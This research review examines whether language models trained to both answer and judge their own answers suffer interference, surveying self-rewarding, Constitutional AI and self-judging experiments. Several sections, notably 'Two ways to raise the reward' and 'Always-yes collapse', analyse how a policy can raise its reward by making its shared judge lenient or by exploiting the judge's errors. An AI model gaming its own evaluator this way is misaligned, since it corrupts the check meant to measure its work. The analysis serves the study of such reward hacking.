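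*CoEvo* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) trained one Qwen3-8B model both to propose diagnostic problems and to solve them. On industrial faults, the shared model reached the right conclusion through valid steps in 92.7% of cases. Using separate models for the two roles lowered this by 3.6 points. The two roles use the same knowledge in opposite directions, since the proposer works forward from a cause to its effects and the solver works backward from the effects to the cause. A fixed set of domain rules supplies every verdict, so neither role judges the other.

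The incentives of a policy and its judge conflict more than those of these pairs. A bad summary doesn't help a planner, but a policy gets more reward whenever its judge wrongly accepts an answer. In CoEvo, the rules don't change with the model, so neither role can benefit from the other's misjudgments.

### Evidence for separate weights

A limited literature search found no experiment in which separate language models for answering and judging clearly beat a shared model trained on the same data. Such an experiment may still exist, and related work gives several reasons to seriously consider using separate models.

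The clearest evidence that separate networks can work better comes from classical reinforcement learning. Separate policy and value networks beat shared ones on most of the simulated-robot tasks and in one of the Procgen experiments. In one of the Meta-World comparisons, using a separate network for each task worked best. These networks started from random weights, so the results may not carry over to pretrained language models.

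In the *Guided Verifier* experiments, too, a model trained as a verifier helped the solver more than saved copies of the solver did. But the copies had not been trained to judge, so the result doesn't show whether a judge needs its own weights.

Some developers of shared models also expect interference. In *Sci-CoE*, He, Feng and colleagues (2026) train one network to solve science questions and to write strategies for checking the solutions. As a precaution, they update it on the solutions first and then on the strategies, because they think optimizing both jointly could make training unstable. They did not measure this effect.

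*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) gives more direct evidence that sharing changes a role. In one of its workflows, three generators feed an aggregator, which is closer to a judge than a planner is because it has to weigh up several answers. The paper compares one adapter shared by all roles with a separate adapter for each. The table shows, in KL divergence, how far each role's outputs had moved by step 290 in the 1.7-billion-parameter runs.

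| | Generators | Aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | 10.8 | 0.17 |
| Shared adapter | 1.14 | 4.67 |

With a shared adapter, the aggregator moved about 27 times as far as it did with separate adapters, while the generators moved about a tenth as far. Training the generators may have changed the aggregator as a side effect, though the aggregator's own training could also have contributed.

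Larger movement doesn't necessarily hurt performance. The run with separate adapters was the one that declined after peaking at step 190, and its generators became far more random. Separate weights also didn't reliably keep the aggregator stable. In the 4-billion-parameter run with separate adapters, the aggregator's divergence reached 10.8 at step 130 before falling to 0.15. Other runs with separate adapters did not decline.

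### How fair were the comparisons?

In most of these experiments, the separate version had more weights but less data for each network.

| Comparison | Lead for sharing (points) | Weights in the separate version | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, adapters | 0.4 | Slightly more | Same |
| Lu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6 (instructions), 3.0 (mathematics) | Twice as many | Split by role |
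| Liu, Zang and colleagues, vision-language model, plain GRPO | 1.3 (answering), 1.7 (judging) | Twice as many | Split by role |
| Wu and colleagues | 3.5 | Twice as many | Split by role |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3.6 | Two models | Not given with the result |

The shared model had its smallest lead in the comparison that gave both versions the same data. Splitting the data is a plausible explanation for the larger leads elsewhere, but this comparison can't confirm it because it also separated the roles only partly. Splitting the data also reduces the amount of training, because a network with half the examples gets half as many updates from the same number of passes.

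A better test than giving each separate network all the data would be to let each one train on the mixture of policy and critic examples that best suits its role. Two networks trained on the same mixture would just be two copies of the shared model. If a specialist trained on its own best mixture did better than the shared model, the difference would be the performance the shared model loses by compromising between the two roles.

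Lu and colleagues' experiments with different mixtures come close to this test for answering. Equal parts of preferences, reasoning problems and instructions gave the best AlpacaEval score. The best mixture for mathematics raised the average only from 35.66 to 35.77, so the equal mixture was best or nearly best on both measures. Their RewardBench results don't include the equal mixture, so its effect on judging is unknown.

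There are other reasons to suspect that the published results make sharing look better than it is. Every comparison in the table comes from researchers who were proposing a shared design, and they had more reason to tune that design than the alternative. The models in these comparisons also had at most 8 billion parameters. Liu, Zang and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model, but no single-role versions to compare it with. The effect of size is uncertain. Larger models have more capacity and might share even more easily, but in Chen and colleagues' experiments, mixing the two skills hurt only the largest model.

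Most of the evidence also comes from training where something besides the model's own judgement indicated which answers were good. SPARK had an answer key, CoEvo had domain rules, and URPO had labelled preferences. Huang and colleagues' method started from captions already known to be correct, so almost any valid edit produced a wrong one. Preference labels can matter a lot. When Lu and colleagues removed the preference data but kept the mathematics, coding and self-scored instructions, the judge scored only 62.4 on RewardBench, better than the original model's 57.2 but far below the separate reward model's 83.55.

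## How did judging hold up in self-rewarding and constitutional training?

Self-rewarding training relies mostly on the model's own judgments, so a judge that got worse would do more damage there than in training with outside labels. In the published experiments, the judge's ranking accuracy mostly changed little from round to round. Training stalled at least partly for reasons other than a worsening judge, including noisy labels, a bias towards long answers, and pairs of answers that became too similar to learn from.

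### Where Constitutional AI shares weights

People often describe Constitutional AI as a model judging itself, but in its reinforcement learning stage a separate model supplies the reward. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, developed the method at Anthropic to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. People write about ten principles, called the constitution, and training then has two stages. The first is supervised:

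1. A model trained to be helpful, but not to avoid harm, answers a prompt designed to provoke harmful behaviour.
2. The same model criticizes its answer according to a principle drawn at random, then rewrites the answer. It does this several times.
3. A pretrained language model learns to imitate the final rewrites.

Reinforcement learning follows:

1. The model from the supervised stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
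2. A language model sees both answers and one principle, and picks the better answer.
3. These choices, mixed with human comparisons for helpfulness, train a preference model that can score any answer.
4. The preference model's scores serve as the reward for training the policy.

The same weights both answer and judge during the critiques, but they aren't being trained then. The rewrites are then used to train a different, pretrained model. During reinforcement learning, the preference model is separate from the policy and, as Yuan and colleagues point out, fixed. Gradient conflict therefore can't occur, and training the policy can't change the judge, although the policy can still exploit the preference model's errors. People still supply all the labels for helpfulness.

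Before relying on language models as judges, Bai and colleagues tested whether they could judge well enough. On 221 older comparisons between a better and a worse answer, models chose correctly well over 90% of the time, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones. The larger models did much better when they reasoned before choosing. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Crowdworkers preferred the assistant trained on the models' judgments of harm to assistants trained on human ones.

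These results support using a model's verdicts in place of human labels for a single pass of training. They provide little evidence about whether a model still judges well after repeated training, because no judge in this design is trained repeatedly. Anthropic may also have changed its procedure since 2022.

### One round of self-rewarding

Yuan and colleagues dropped the separate preference model and let the judge change from one round to the next. They started with Llama 2 70B and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they took a version of the model trained only on the answers and had it score answers that people had already ranked, with a justification for each score. They kept only the judgments that ranked the answers in the same order as people had, so the initial judge was trained to agree with human rankings.

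The resulting model is $M_1$. In the next round, a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat, writes new prompts, and $M_1$ answers them and scores its own answers. The best and worst answers form 3,964 pairs, and DPO training on these pairs turns $M_1$ into $M_2$.

In the following round, $M_2$ writes and scores the answers, and training on 6,942 new pairs produces $M_3$. In each round, all the scoring is done before training starts, so the judge changes only between rounds. In Chen and Pan's image generator, by contrast, the judge changed during the run. The procedure also relies on outside models. It takes prompts from Llama 2-Chat and uses Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, to compare answers from successive checkpoints and decide when to stop training.

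The initial supervised stage tests whether learning to judge hurts answering. Yuan and colleagues trained one model with the judging examples and one without, then had GPT-4 compare their answers to 256 prompts. The model with judging examples won 30.5% of the comparisons and the other won 30.9%, a difference of one prompt, and the rest were ties. With so few prompts, the 95% interval around the difference extends about 10 points either way, so the test rules out a large drop in answer quality but not a modest one. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the model with judging examples scored 60.3%, compared with 50.7% for the other. This result comes from a single pair of runs, but it agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that judge training can improve answering.

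### Judging accuracy between rounds

Yuan and colleagues tested the judge by measuring how often it ranked two answers in the same order as human raters. The model trained without judging examples agreed with the raters 65.1% of the time, compared with 78.7% for $M_1$, 80.4% for $M_2$ and 81.7% for $M_3$. The human-checked examples added 13.6 points, and two rounds of self-reward added 3.0. The test set contained 541 answers, which make roughly 500 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of nearly 2 points. The gains from self-reward could be due to chance, but a large decline is very unlikely.

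Training the model only on answers apparently didn't ruin its judging. The wording of the judging prompt mattered more than any of the training. When Yuan and colleagues switched to a prompt that described five levels of quality, the answer-only model's judging accuracy dropped from 65.1% to 26.6%.

Another run of the procedure left out the judging examples. The resulting model often failed to follow the scoring format, and when it did give a score, it was usually 4 out of 5. Since the procedure discards ties, the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 usable pairs. The model still improved, but far less than with the judging examples. In this case, a poor judge slowed training mainly by providing too few training pairs.

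### Judging the judgments

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, argued that self-rewarding levels off because it trains the model to answer but not to judge. They added a third role, the meta-judge, in which the same model compares two of its own judgments. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they first trained the model on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to every prompt and judged each answer 11 times. The researchers then built training pairs for the judge:

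1. For each prompt, they selected the answer whose scores varied most.
2. The meta-judge compared the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders.
3. An Elo calculation, the method used to rate chess players, turned the results into a ranking.
4. The top and bottom judgments became a DPO pair.

The first two rounds trained both answering and judging, and the last two trained only answering. In a control run, Wu, Yuan and colleagues left out the judge training altogether. After the supervised stage, the control's judge could change only as a side effect of training the policy, which makes the run useful evidence about judge rewriting.

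They measured the judge in three ways. They compared its rankings of human-written answers with people's rankings, and its choices within 170 pairs of answers with GPT-4's choices. They also had the judge pick its own best and worst answers from a set of seven, then checked whether GPT-4 agreed.

| Agreement (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, control | 63.2 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 61.5 |
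| People, Meta-Rewarding | 63.2 | 57.7 | 66.6 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4 on 170 pairs, control | 51.5 | 56.5 | 52.7 | 55.7 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4 on 170 pairs, Meta-Rewarding | 51.5 | 56.5 | 55.1 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4 on the judge's own picks, control | 61.7 | 55.2 | 54.9 | 61.1 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4 on the judge's own picks, Meta-Rewarding | 61.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 | 63.4 | 64.5 |

After four rounds, the control's agreement with people was 1.7 points lower than at the start, well within the margin of error. This result shows little sign that training the policy made the judge worse at ranking. However, the judge's agreement had little room to fall, since random choices would agree about half the time. The human-written answers may also have been easier or harder to rank than the answers the judge saw during training.

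The evidence that Meta-Rewarding improves judging is also weaker than Wu, Yuan and colleagues suggest. They emphasize its closer agreement with GPT-4, but with 170 pairs the margin of error is about 7 points either way. On the judge's own picks, Meta-Rewarding led clearly in the second round but no longer did by the fourth. Agreement with people peaked in the second round and then fell back to its starting level. The researchers attribute this decline to the model's answers becoming less like the human-written ones in the test.

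Meta-Rewarding produced better answers than the control. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose to 39.4%, against 35.5% for the control. In the last round, Meta-Rewarding gained 4.0 points and the control only 0.6. But by then the control's judge had caught up on its own picks, so this measure of judging doesn't explain why the control levelled off. On Arena-Hard, which has harder questions, the final scores were 29.1 for Meta-Rewarding and 27.3 for the control, each with a margin of about 2 points.

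The experiment also shows how a judge can go wrong when it learns from its own judgments. When two judgments of the same answer gave different scores, the meta-judge preferred the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on those preferences raised the judge's average score for the original model's answers from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5. The higher average matters only because scores near the maximum leave less room to separate good answers from very good ones.

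The meta-judge had no training examples of its own, so the jump from 63% to 98% must come from training the other two roles, from changes in the judgments it compared, or both. If training the other roles caused it, the jump is the clearest case in these self-rewarding experiments of one role altering another. The judge's generous scoring, however, came from training on bad judging labels, so it doesn't show that learning to answer interferes with learning to judge.

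### Longer answers

Answer length makes it hard to infer the model's quality as a judge from its win rates. On AlpacaEval, Yuan and colleagues' model beat GPT-4 Turbo in 9.94% of comparisons after the supervised stage, 15.38% after one round of self-reward and 20.44% after two. Over the same period, its answers became 2.3 times as long. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge answers, and such judges tend to prefer long ones, so part of the increase in win rate may reflect length alone.

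Longer answers probably don't explain all of the improvement. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found that the models improved in the same order. But human readers can favour longer answers too. The gains were small in mathematics and reasoning, and accuracy on some factual tests declined. On Natural Questions, for example, it fell from 35.5% after the supervised stage to 31.9% after the last round.

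In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied Yuan and colleagues' method to Mistral-7B-Instruct and reported AlpacaEval results with and without a correction for length. The comparison shows how misleading the uncorrected figure can be.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (%) | 16.1 | 26.1 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
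| Win rate corrected for length (%) | 23.5 | 26.7 | 24.8 | 24.0 |
| Answer length (start = 1) | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.58 | 1.85 |

The uncorrected win rate rose in every round, while the corrected one peaked after the first round and ended almost where it began. A judge with a constant preference for long answers could produce this pattern, because each round would reward slightly longer answers. Training need not have changed the judge, though these figures can't rule that out.

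Wu, Yuan and colleagues limited the problem by changing how they chose pairs. They took the shortest of the answers scoring close to the best as the preferred answer, and the longest of those scoring close to the worst as the rejected one. In the control's fourth round, strengthening this rule cut the average length from 2,063 characters to 1,806. The uncorrected win rate dropped by 4.2 points, but the corrected one rose by 1.2. A rule for selecting pairs can therefore reduce the effect of a judge's bias without changing the judge.

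### When a model's two rewards disagree

A self-rewarding model can judge responses through prompted verdicts or through DPO's implicit reward. Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on its prompted verdicts for three rounds and found that the two methods disagreed on 48 to 52% of pairs.

Disagreement this frequent might suggest that the two roles are pulling the model apart. The simpler explanation is that the prompted judge barely worked. On RewardBench, its accuracy was only about 50%. If two judges have accuracies $p$ and $q$ and make independent errors, they agree with probability

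$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

When $p = 0.5$, this equals 0.5 for any $q$, so a judge at chance disagrees half the time even with a perfect judge.

The disagreement on pairs from the previous round is more puzzling. DPO trains the implicit reward to reproduce the previous judge's verdicts on those pairs. If it succeeds, the new prompted judge's verdicts must differ from the old one's about half the time. Training may have changed how the model judges, or the verdicts may be so noisy that the same judge would often give different ones on a second run. Having one unchanged model judge the same pairs twice would help distinguish these explanations.

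Zhou and colleagues also compared three sources of preference labels. The table shows the resulting Mistral-7B models' win rates on AlpacaEval, corrected for length.

| Source of labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted verdicts | 10.7 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Implicit reward | 10.7 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 14.2 |
| Outside reward model | 10.2 | 12.1 | 14.1 | 15.9 |

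The implicit reward changes with the policy's own weights, yet it came fairly close to matching the outside reward model. Sharing weights alone therefore can't explain why the version with prompted verdicts stalled. The poor accuracy of those verdicts is a more likely reason.

To address this, they train only on pairs where both judges agree and add a loss that pulls the two judges' predictions together. They also average verdicts over four judging prompts and penalize length. Together, these changes raised the corrected win rate to 24.9%. On RewardBench, the verdicts that the two judges agreed on were more accurate than either judge's verdicts overall. But both judges can make the same mistake, and the added loss rewards agreement even when they are wrong.

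### Noisy labels and overconfidence

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) looked for inconsistency between successive rounds. They used the implicit reward as the judge because models of about 7 billion parameters judged poorly when prompted. After each round, they compared the current model's ranking of five answers with the previous model's. Their measure, $C$, is the share of answer pairs that both models ranked in the same order, so random rankings would score about 0.5.

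With ordinary self-rewarding on Llama-3, $C$ was 0.39 after one round and 0.46 after two. Both models chose the same best and worst answers for only 3% of prompts after the first round and 12% after the second, compared with 5% expected by chance. Training the policy changes the implicit reward by definition, so this low agreement is weaker evidence of severe judge rewriting than it appears. The unstable rankings also did little visible harm to Llama-3, whose average accuracy on five question-answering tests stayed between 80 and 81%.

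CREAM uses the consistency score to make training less confident. It minimizes

$$-C\log\sigma(u) - (1-C)\log\sigma(-u),$$

where $u$ is the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. The derivative with respect to $u$ is $\sigma(u) - C$, so the loss stops pushing the answers apart once $\sigma(u)$ reaches $C$. If $C$ is 0.73, for instance, this happens when $u$ is about 1. Ordinary DPO corresponds to $C = 1$ and never stops, even when the label is wrong or the two answers are equally good.

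The effect was largest on Llama-2, a weaker model. The table shows Llama-2's average accuracy on the same five tests. The version with a fixed value of $C$ doesn't measure consistency, and the last version takes its labels from an outside reward model and the correct answers.

| Llama-2 | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| Fixed $C$ | 49.35 | 48.22 | 49.95 |
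| CREAM | 49.35 | 48.83 | 50.51 |
| Outside labels | 49.35 | 58.86 | 59.35 |

Ordinary self-rewarding lost more than 9 points. Softening the labels with a fixed $C$ prevented the whole loss, and measuring consistency added only about half a point more. This would be expected if the main problem were overconfident training on noisy labels. If shared weights had prevented the model from both answering and judging, softening the labels should have helped less. Measuring consistency mattered more on Llama-3, raising final accuracy from 81.29% with a fixed $C$ to 83.37%.

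CREAM also raised $C$ to 0.92 by the second round, but this may overstate how much the judge improved. A softer loss changes the model less in each round, which would make successive rankings more alike even if they were no more accurate. Wang, He and colleagues report that CREAM's rankings were more accurate than those of ordinary self-rewarding, although accuracy remained below about 70%.

The consistency check also worked better for Llama-2 when it compared the model's rankings with the outside judge's instead of the previous model's. Average accuracy after one round was 50.2% rather than 48.8%. For Llama-3 the choice made almost no difference, which suggests that checking a model against its earlier self is most useful when the model is already a decent judge.

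### Answers that become too alike

Even a perfect judge can't teach a model much if the answers it compares are nearly the same. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argue that self-rewarding levels off for this reason. The direction of the DPO update is

$$\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. A language model writes one token at a time, so if two answers start with the same sentences, the gradients for those sentences are identical and cancel. The paper gives a theorem that extends this to answers with different words but similar internal representations. Its proof treats text as a continuous quantity, which it isn't, so the theorem is better read as an illustration than as a guarantee.

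The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds and had GPT-4o-mini score the preferred and rejected answers. The gap between their scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size, while the internal representations of the two answers grew more similar. The gap would also shrink if Llama had become worse at picking the best and worst answers, but the growing similarity makes it more likely that the answers converged.

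Their remedy keeps the two sides of each pair apart:

1. The rejected answer comes from the initial model whenever that model's worst answer scores lower than the current model's worst.
2. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary, stronger model.
3. That model writes more answers, and its best one becomes the preferred answer if it scores higher than the current best.
4. The current model trains on the improved pairs.

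The current model still does all the judging. On AlpacaEval, two rounds of this method had a win rate of 29.44%, compared with 19.69% for four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, which took about as much computation. Correcting for length reduces the lead from 9.8 points to 8.0. Four rounds using old rejected answers without the temporary model reached 29.06%, so most of the benefit came from the old rejected answers.

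The benefit varied a lot between models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the length-corrected win rate was 34.0% with the new method and 21.5% with ordinary self-rewarding. For Llama-3.1-70B, the new method led by only 3.1 points after correcting for length and 0.8 before. A problem that seriously affects small models may matter less for large ones.

### The same plateau with an outside judge

If interference caused self-rewarding to level off, using a fixed outside judge should prevent the plateau. Wang, Wang and colleagues ran ordinary self-rewarding on Llama-3.1-8B using the model's own verdicts, then using verdicts from two versions of AutoJ, a language model trained to evaluate answers. AutoJ shares no weights with the policy and stays fixed during training. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates, which started at 8.7%.

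| Judge | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 13.3 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 19.9 |
| AutoJ, 6 billion parameters | 16.3 | 18.2 | 19.6 | 21.0 |
| AutoJ, 13 billion parameters | 14.6 | 19.4 | 21.4 | 19.6 |

The gains shrank with all three judges, and with the larger AutoJ the score fell in the last round, so gains can level off even when the policy and judge don't share weights. Wang, He and colleagues' results also suggest this, since Llama-3's accuracy with outside labels reached 83.1% in the first round and fell to 82.1% in the second. The new way of choosing pairs also helped with both outside judges. After one round, the score reached 22.7% with the smaller judge and 26.6% with the larger one.

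Outside judges had the length problem too. The larger AutoJ seemed far better than self-judgment, with a final win rate of 28.9% compared with 19.7%, but correcting for length removed the difference. When the researchers combined the larger AutoJ with their new pairs, a second round raised the uncorrected win rate from 31.3% to 35.4% but lowered the corrected one from 26.6% to 19.9%. An independent judge isn't necessarily better at the start either. In Wu, Yuan and colleagues' first round, a 34-billion-parameter outside reward model produced a corrected win rate of 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for Meta-Rewarding's self-judgment.

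These comparisons do not rule out interference. AutoJ is fixed, but it also differs from the self-judge in size, training and biases, so some advantage of self-judgment could hide a harmful effect of shared weights. A frozen copy of $M_1$ would be a better control because it would start with the same accuracy and biases as the live judge, including any preference for its own style, and would differ only in missing the later updates. None of the main experiments in these five self-rewarding papers used one throughout training.

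## Can training the policy change the judge itself?

Training a policy can damage a judge that shares its weights, even when the training objective isn't designed to change the judge. The best evidence comes from an image generator whose judge became about twice as likely to prefer a bad image to a good one. For language models the evidence is mixed. In one experiment a self-judging model lost much of its accuracy, but the researchers didn't measure whether the judge had changed. In several others the judge stayed about as good as before or improved.

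### Two ways to raise the reward

Suppose a policy gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y)$, and a judge with the same weights $\theta$ gives that answer the score $R_\theta(y)$. The expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R_\theta(y).$$

A change in $\theta$ alters both factors, so the product rule gives two terms. Because $\nabla\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the gradient is

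$$\nabla J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{policy term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla R_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{judge term}}.$$

The policy term shifts probability towards answers that score well, while the judge term raises the scores of answers the policy already gives. If the reward has its own weights, the judge term is zero, leaving the usual policy gradient, which *iGRPO* (2026) derives for this case.

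Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The expected reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. If the model doubles its share of correct answers to 40%, the reward rises to 0.54. It also rises to 0.54 if the answers stay the same and the judge starts accepting 45% of the wrong ones, so we can't tell from the reward alone which change occurred.

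In this example, becoming more lenient also raises the reward more than answering better does. Each extra percentage point of correct answers adds 0.006 to the reward, while accepting an extra percentage point of the wrong answers adds 0.008, because wrong answers are common. Leniency then weakens the incentive to improve. Once the judge accepts 45% of wrong answers, an extra percentage point of correct answers adds only 0.0045.

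GRPO and DPO leave out the judge term because they treat the scores as fixed numbers, which programmers call stopping the gradient. But the term can return by accident when the judge writes its verdict as text. If the score is the probability of the verdict "Yes", rewarding the model for writing "Yes" updates it in exactly the direction that raises the score. A training pipeline therefore teaches the judge to be lenient if it treats the answer and the verdict as one output and reinforces all of it when the verdict is favourable.

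### The side effect that remains

Stopping the gradient doesn't keep the judge still. Let $u$ be the direction in which the policy term moves the shared weights, and $\eta$ the learning rate. One training step changes the score of any fixed answer $y'$ by about

$$\Delta R(y') \approx \eta\,\nabla R_\theta(y')\cdot u.$$

Training the policy doesn't change the judge if their weights are separate, but if they share weights, it does, except by coincidence. When training covers both roles, the judge's own gradient can correct some of the damage, but a judge that gets no training of its own lacks this correction.

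A small step along the judge term always raises the average score, but the side effect of a policy step can raise or lower the score of a given answer. GRPO and DPO use only comparisons, so they depend on the gap between the scores of two answers, $a$ and $b$, which changes by about $\eta\,(\nabla R_\theta(a) - \nabla R_\theta(b))\cdot u$.

Suppose the policy update is (1, 2), and the gradient of the judge's score is (1, 0) for a correct answer and (0, 1) for a wrong one. With $\eta = 0.01$, each step raises the correct answer's score by 0.01 and the wrong answer's by 0.02. If the correct answer starts 0.05 ahead, the judge scores the wrong one higher after six steps. With an update of (2, 1), the correct answer's lead would grow.

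Small effects can add up over a long run. If each step pushed the gap in a random direction, 2,000 steps would typically move it about 45 times as far as one step, since the sum of random changes grows with the square root of their number. If every step pushed the same way, they would move it 2,000 times as far as one step. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) assumes that the relative influence of one training input on others stays fairly stable during training, which would make steady accumulation more likely. It measures this influence by the product of the model's gradients at the two inputs.

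*Janus-MOPD* (2026) splits the effect that training on one input has on the output for another into three factors: how far that output can move, how strongly the weights couple the two inputs, and the direction of the update. A judging prompt contains the question and an answer to it, so its coupling with answering is probably not negligible. The formula can't predict whether that coupling helps or hurts the judge.

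Other experiments show that training on one input can affect another through shared weights, although they measure answers, not judgments. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied models that could earn reward through a shortcut and measured how training on other prompts changed the probability of using it. This influence was exactly zero when each prompt had its own copy of the weights. With shared weights, it rose from 6.6 to 12.2 as the shortcut worked on more prompts. Sharing weights made the shortcut less likely when it worked on only 1 prompt in 64 and more likely when it worked on all of them.

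In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) rewarded a small language model for agreeing with the majority vote of its own answers. This kind of training improves reasoning at first, but often ends with the model giving the same answer to every problem. Removing the direction in weight space that the problems shared prevented this collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. In Ding's mathematical model, the number of training problems needed for collapse is inversely proportional to the square of the coupling strength, so halving the coupling would allow four times as many problems. The experiment used a majority vote rather than a prompted judge, but it shows that shared weights can make a tolerable self-reward destructive.

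### Always-yes collapse

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, studied self-judging at the AI company Cohere. They trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on prompts with explicit requirements, such as a length limit or a forbidden word:

1. Before training, another model, DeepSeek-R1, turned each prompt into a checklist of yes/no questions.
2. Command R7B wrote several answers to the prompt.
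3. A judge went through the checklist for each answer.
4. GRPO trained the policy with a reward based on the share of items that the judge passed.

They measured the results on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, so the score doesn't depend on any judge.

When Command R7B judged its own answers using the weights being trained, without any safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Dash and colleagues attribute this to "always-yes collapse", in which the judge approves almost every item whether or not the answer meets the requirement. They expect this partly because the judge shares the policy's biases, so it may be most overconfident about the answers the policy is most likely to write. They add that because the judge and policy share weights, training can raise the reward by making the judge more permissive, as in the worked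 example above.

The argument about permissiveness depends on the judge term. GRPO normally leaves it out, and the paper doesn't specify whether the unprotected run also reinforced the verdicts. If training reinforced only the answers, the judge could still have become lenient, but only as a side effect.

Complete collapse, where the judge approves every answer, also can't explain the whole decline. Every advantage would then be zero, and because this run had no penalty for drifting from a reference model, the policy would have stopped changing. For the score to keep falling, the judge must still have distinguished between answers and often favoured the wrong ones.

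If a nearly collapsed judge fully approves seven answers out of eight and gives the other zero, standard GRPO assigns the rejected answer an advantage of about −2.65 and each of the others about +0.38. Rare rejections therefore have a large effect on training, even if they are arbitrary.

Dash and colleagues say only that the decline is "consistent with" always-yes collapse, and they didn't test the judge on a fixed set of answers. Such a test would have been easy, because the program that checks the requirements could have labelled the answers. Without that test, exploitation remains a possible explanation.

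Another of their experiments used a frozen copy of the initial policy as the judge. After 200 steps, the trained model scored 73.83%, almost the same as its starting score. This suggests that judging with the live weights caused the decline, but the two runs weren't matched. The frozen-judge score comes from step 200 and the live-judge score from step 400, and the researchers chose the best learning rate separately for each setting. A frozen judge might also have done damage by step 400, so the 19-point difference between the final scores doesn't measure how much harm came from changing the judge during training.

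The frozen judge's result shows that the judge provided little useful signal at the start. With the same checklists and number of steps, a separate 20-billion-parameter judge raised the score to 82.41%, and a 120-billion-parameter one to 84.00%. The policy could therefore learn from this data, but not from its own initial verdicts. Dash and colleagues did get modest gains from self-judging after they added labelled judging examples and a penalty on suspicious approvals.

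A more direct comparison in text found almost no difference between a run judged by a frozen copy of the initial model and a run judged by the model in training. *What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new answers during training. The judge described what each answer lacked, and the score was the similarity between the answer and this criticism, measured with a separate embedding model.

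On 1,000 test prompts, another language model preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's 52.0% of the time after training with the frozen judge and 51.3% after training with the live one. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Training with random verdicts gave 49.9%, which means the real judges had barely improved the model. Because the policy changed so little, the live judge had little opportunity to change. Stranges and Yang also didn't test the judge itself. Their scoring rule gave an answer a perfect score whenever the judge found nothing missing, so leniency was an obvious way to raise scores.

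### A controlled test in an image generator

The experiment that isolates judge rewriting most clearly is Chen and Pan's comparison of shared and frozen judges in Scale-RAE. The full design crossed this choice with two kinds of judge:

- **The semantic judge** uses the model's language component to decide whether an image matches its prompt. Its score is the strength of the model's preference for answering "Yes".
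- **The denoising judge** adds noise to the generated image's internal representation and scores how well the model can remove it. This says little about whether the image matches the prompt.

In every condition, the researchers trained the same adapters (added weights) for 2,000 steps with five random seeds and left out the judge term. They also fixed the judge's other inputs, including the prompt text and the component that passes images to the language model, so changes in those inputs can't explain a difference between the live and frozen judges.

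The final images were evaluated on two benchmarks that did not supply training rewards. GenEval checks objects and their properties, and DPG-Bench checks many separate details of each image. The table shows changes from the original model's scores of 49.5 on GenEval and 76.9 on DPG-Bench. It also shows the diversity of images generated for the same prompt, relative to the original model.

| Judge | Weights | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Diversity |
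|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Shared | −9.4 | −3.9 | 0.85 |
| Semantic | Frozen | −7.6 | −3.0 | 0.91 |
| Denoising | Shared | −0.2 | Not reported | 0.56 |
| Denoising | Frozen | −0.3 | Not reported | 0.60 |

The denoising conditions lost much more diversity but almost no accuracy, so a general loss of diversity doesn't explain the harm from the semantic judge. Rewarding a model through weights it is training also doesn't always lower accuracy. But the denoising judge is an imperfect control, because its self-reward rose by only about 0.2, compared with 3.8 for the shared semantic judge, and the policy may have found little in it to exploit.

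A fixed test measured the judge's ranking accuracy on 300 prompts, each paired with a good output and a bad one. It used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the judge scores a good output above a bad one. The shared judge's AUC fell from 0.812 to 0.630, so its rate of wrong orderings rose from about 19% to 37%.

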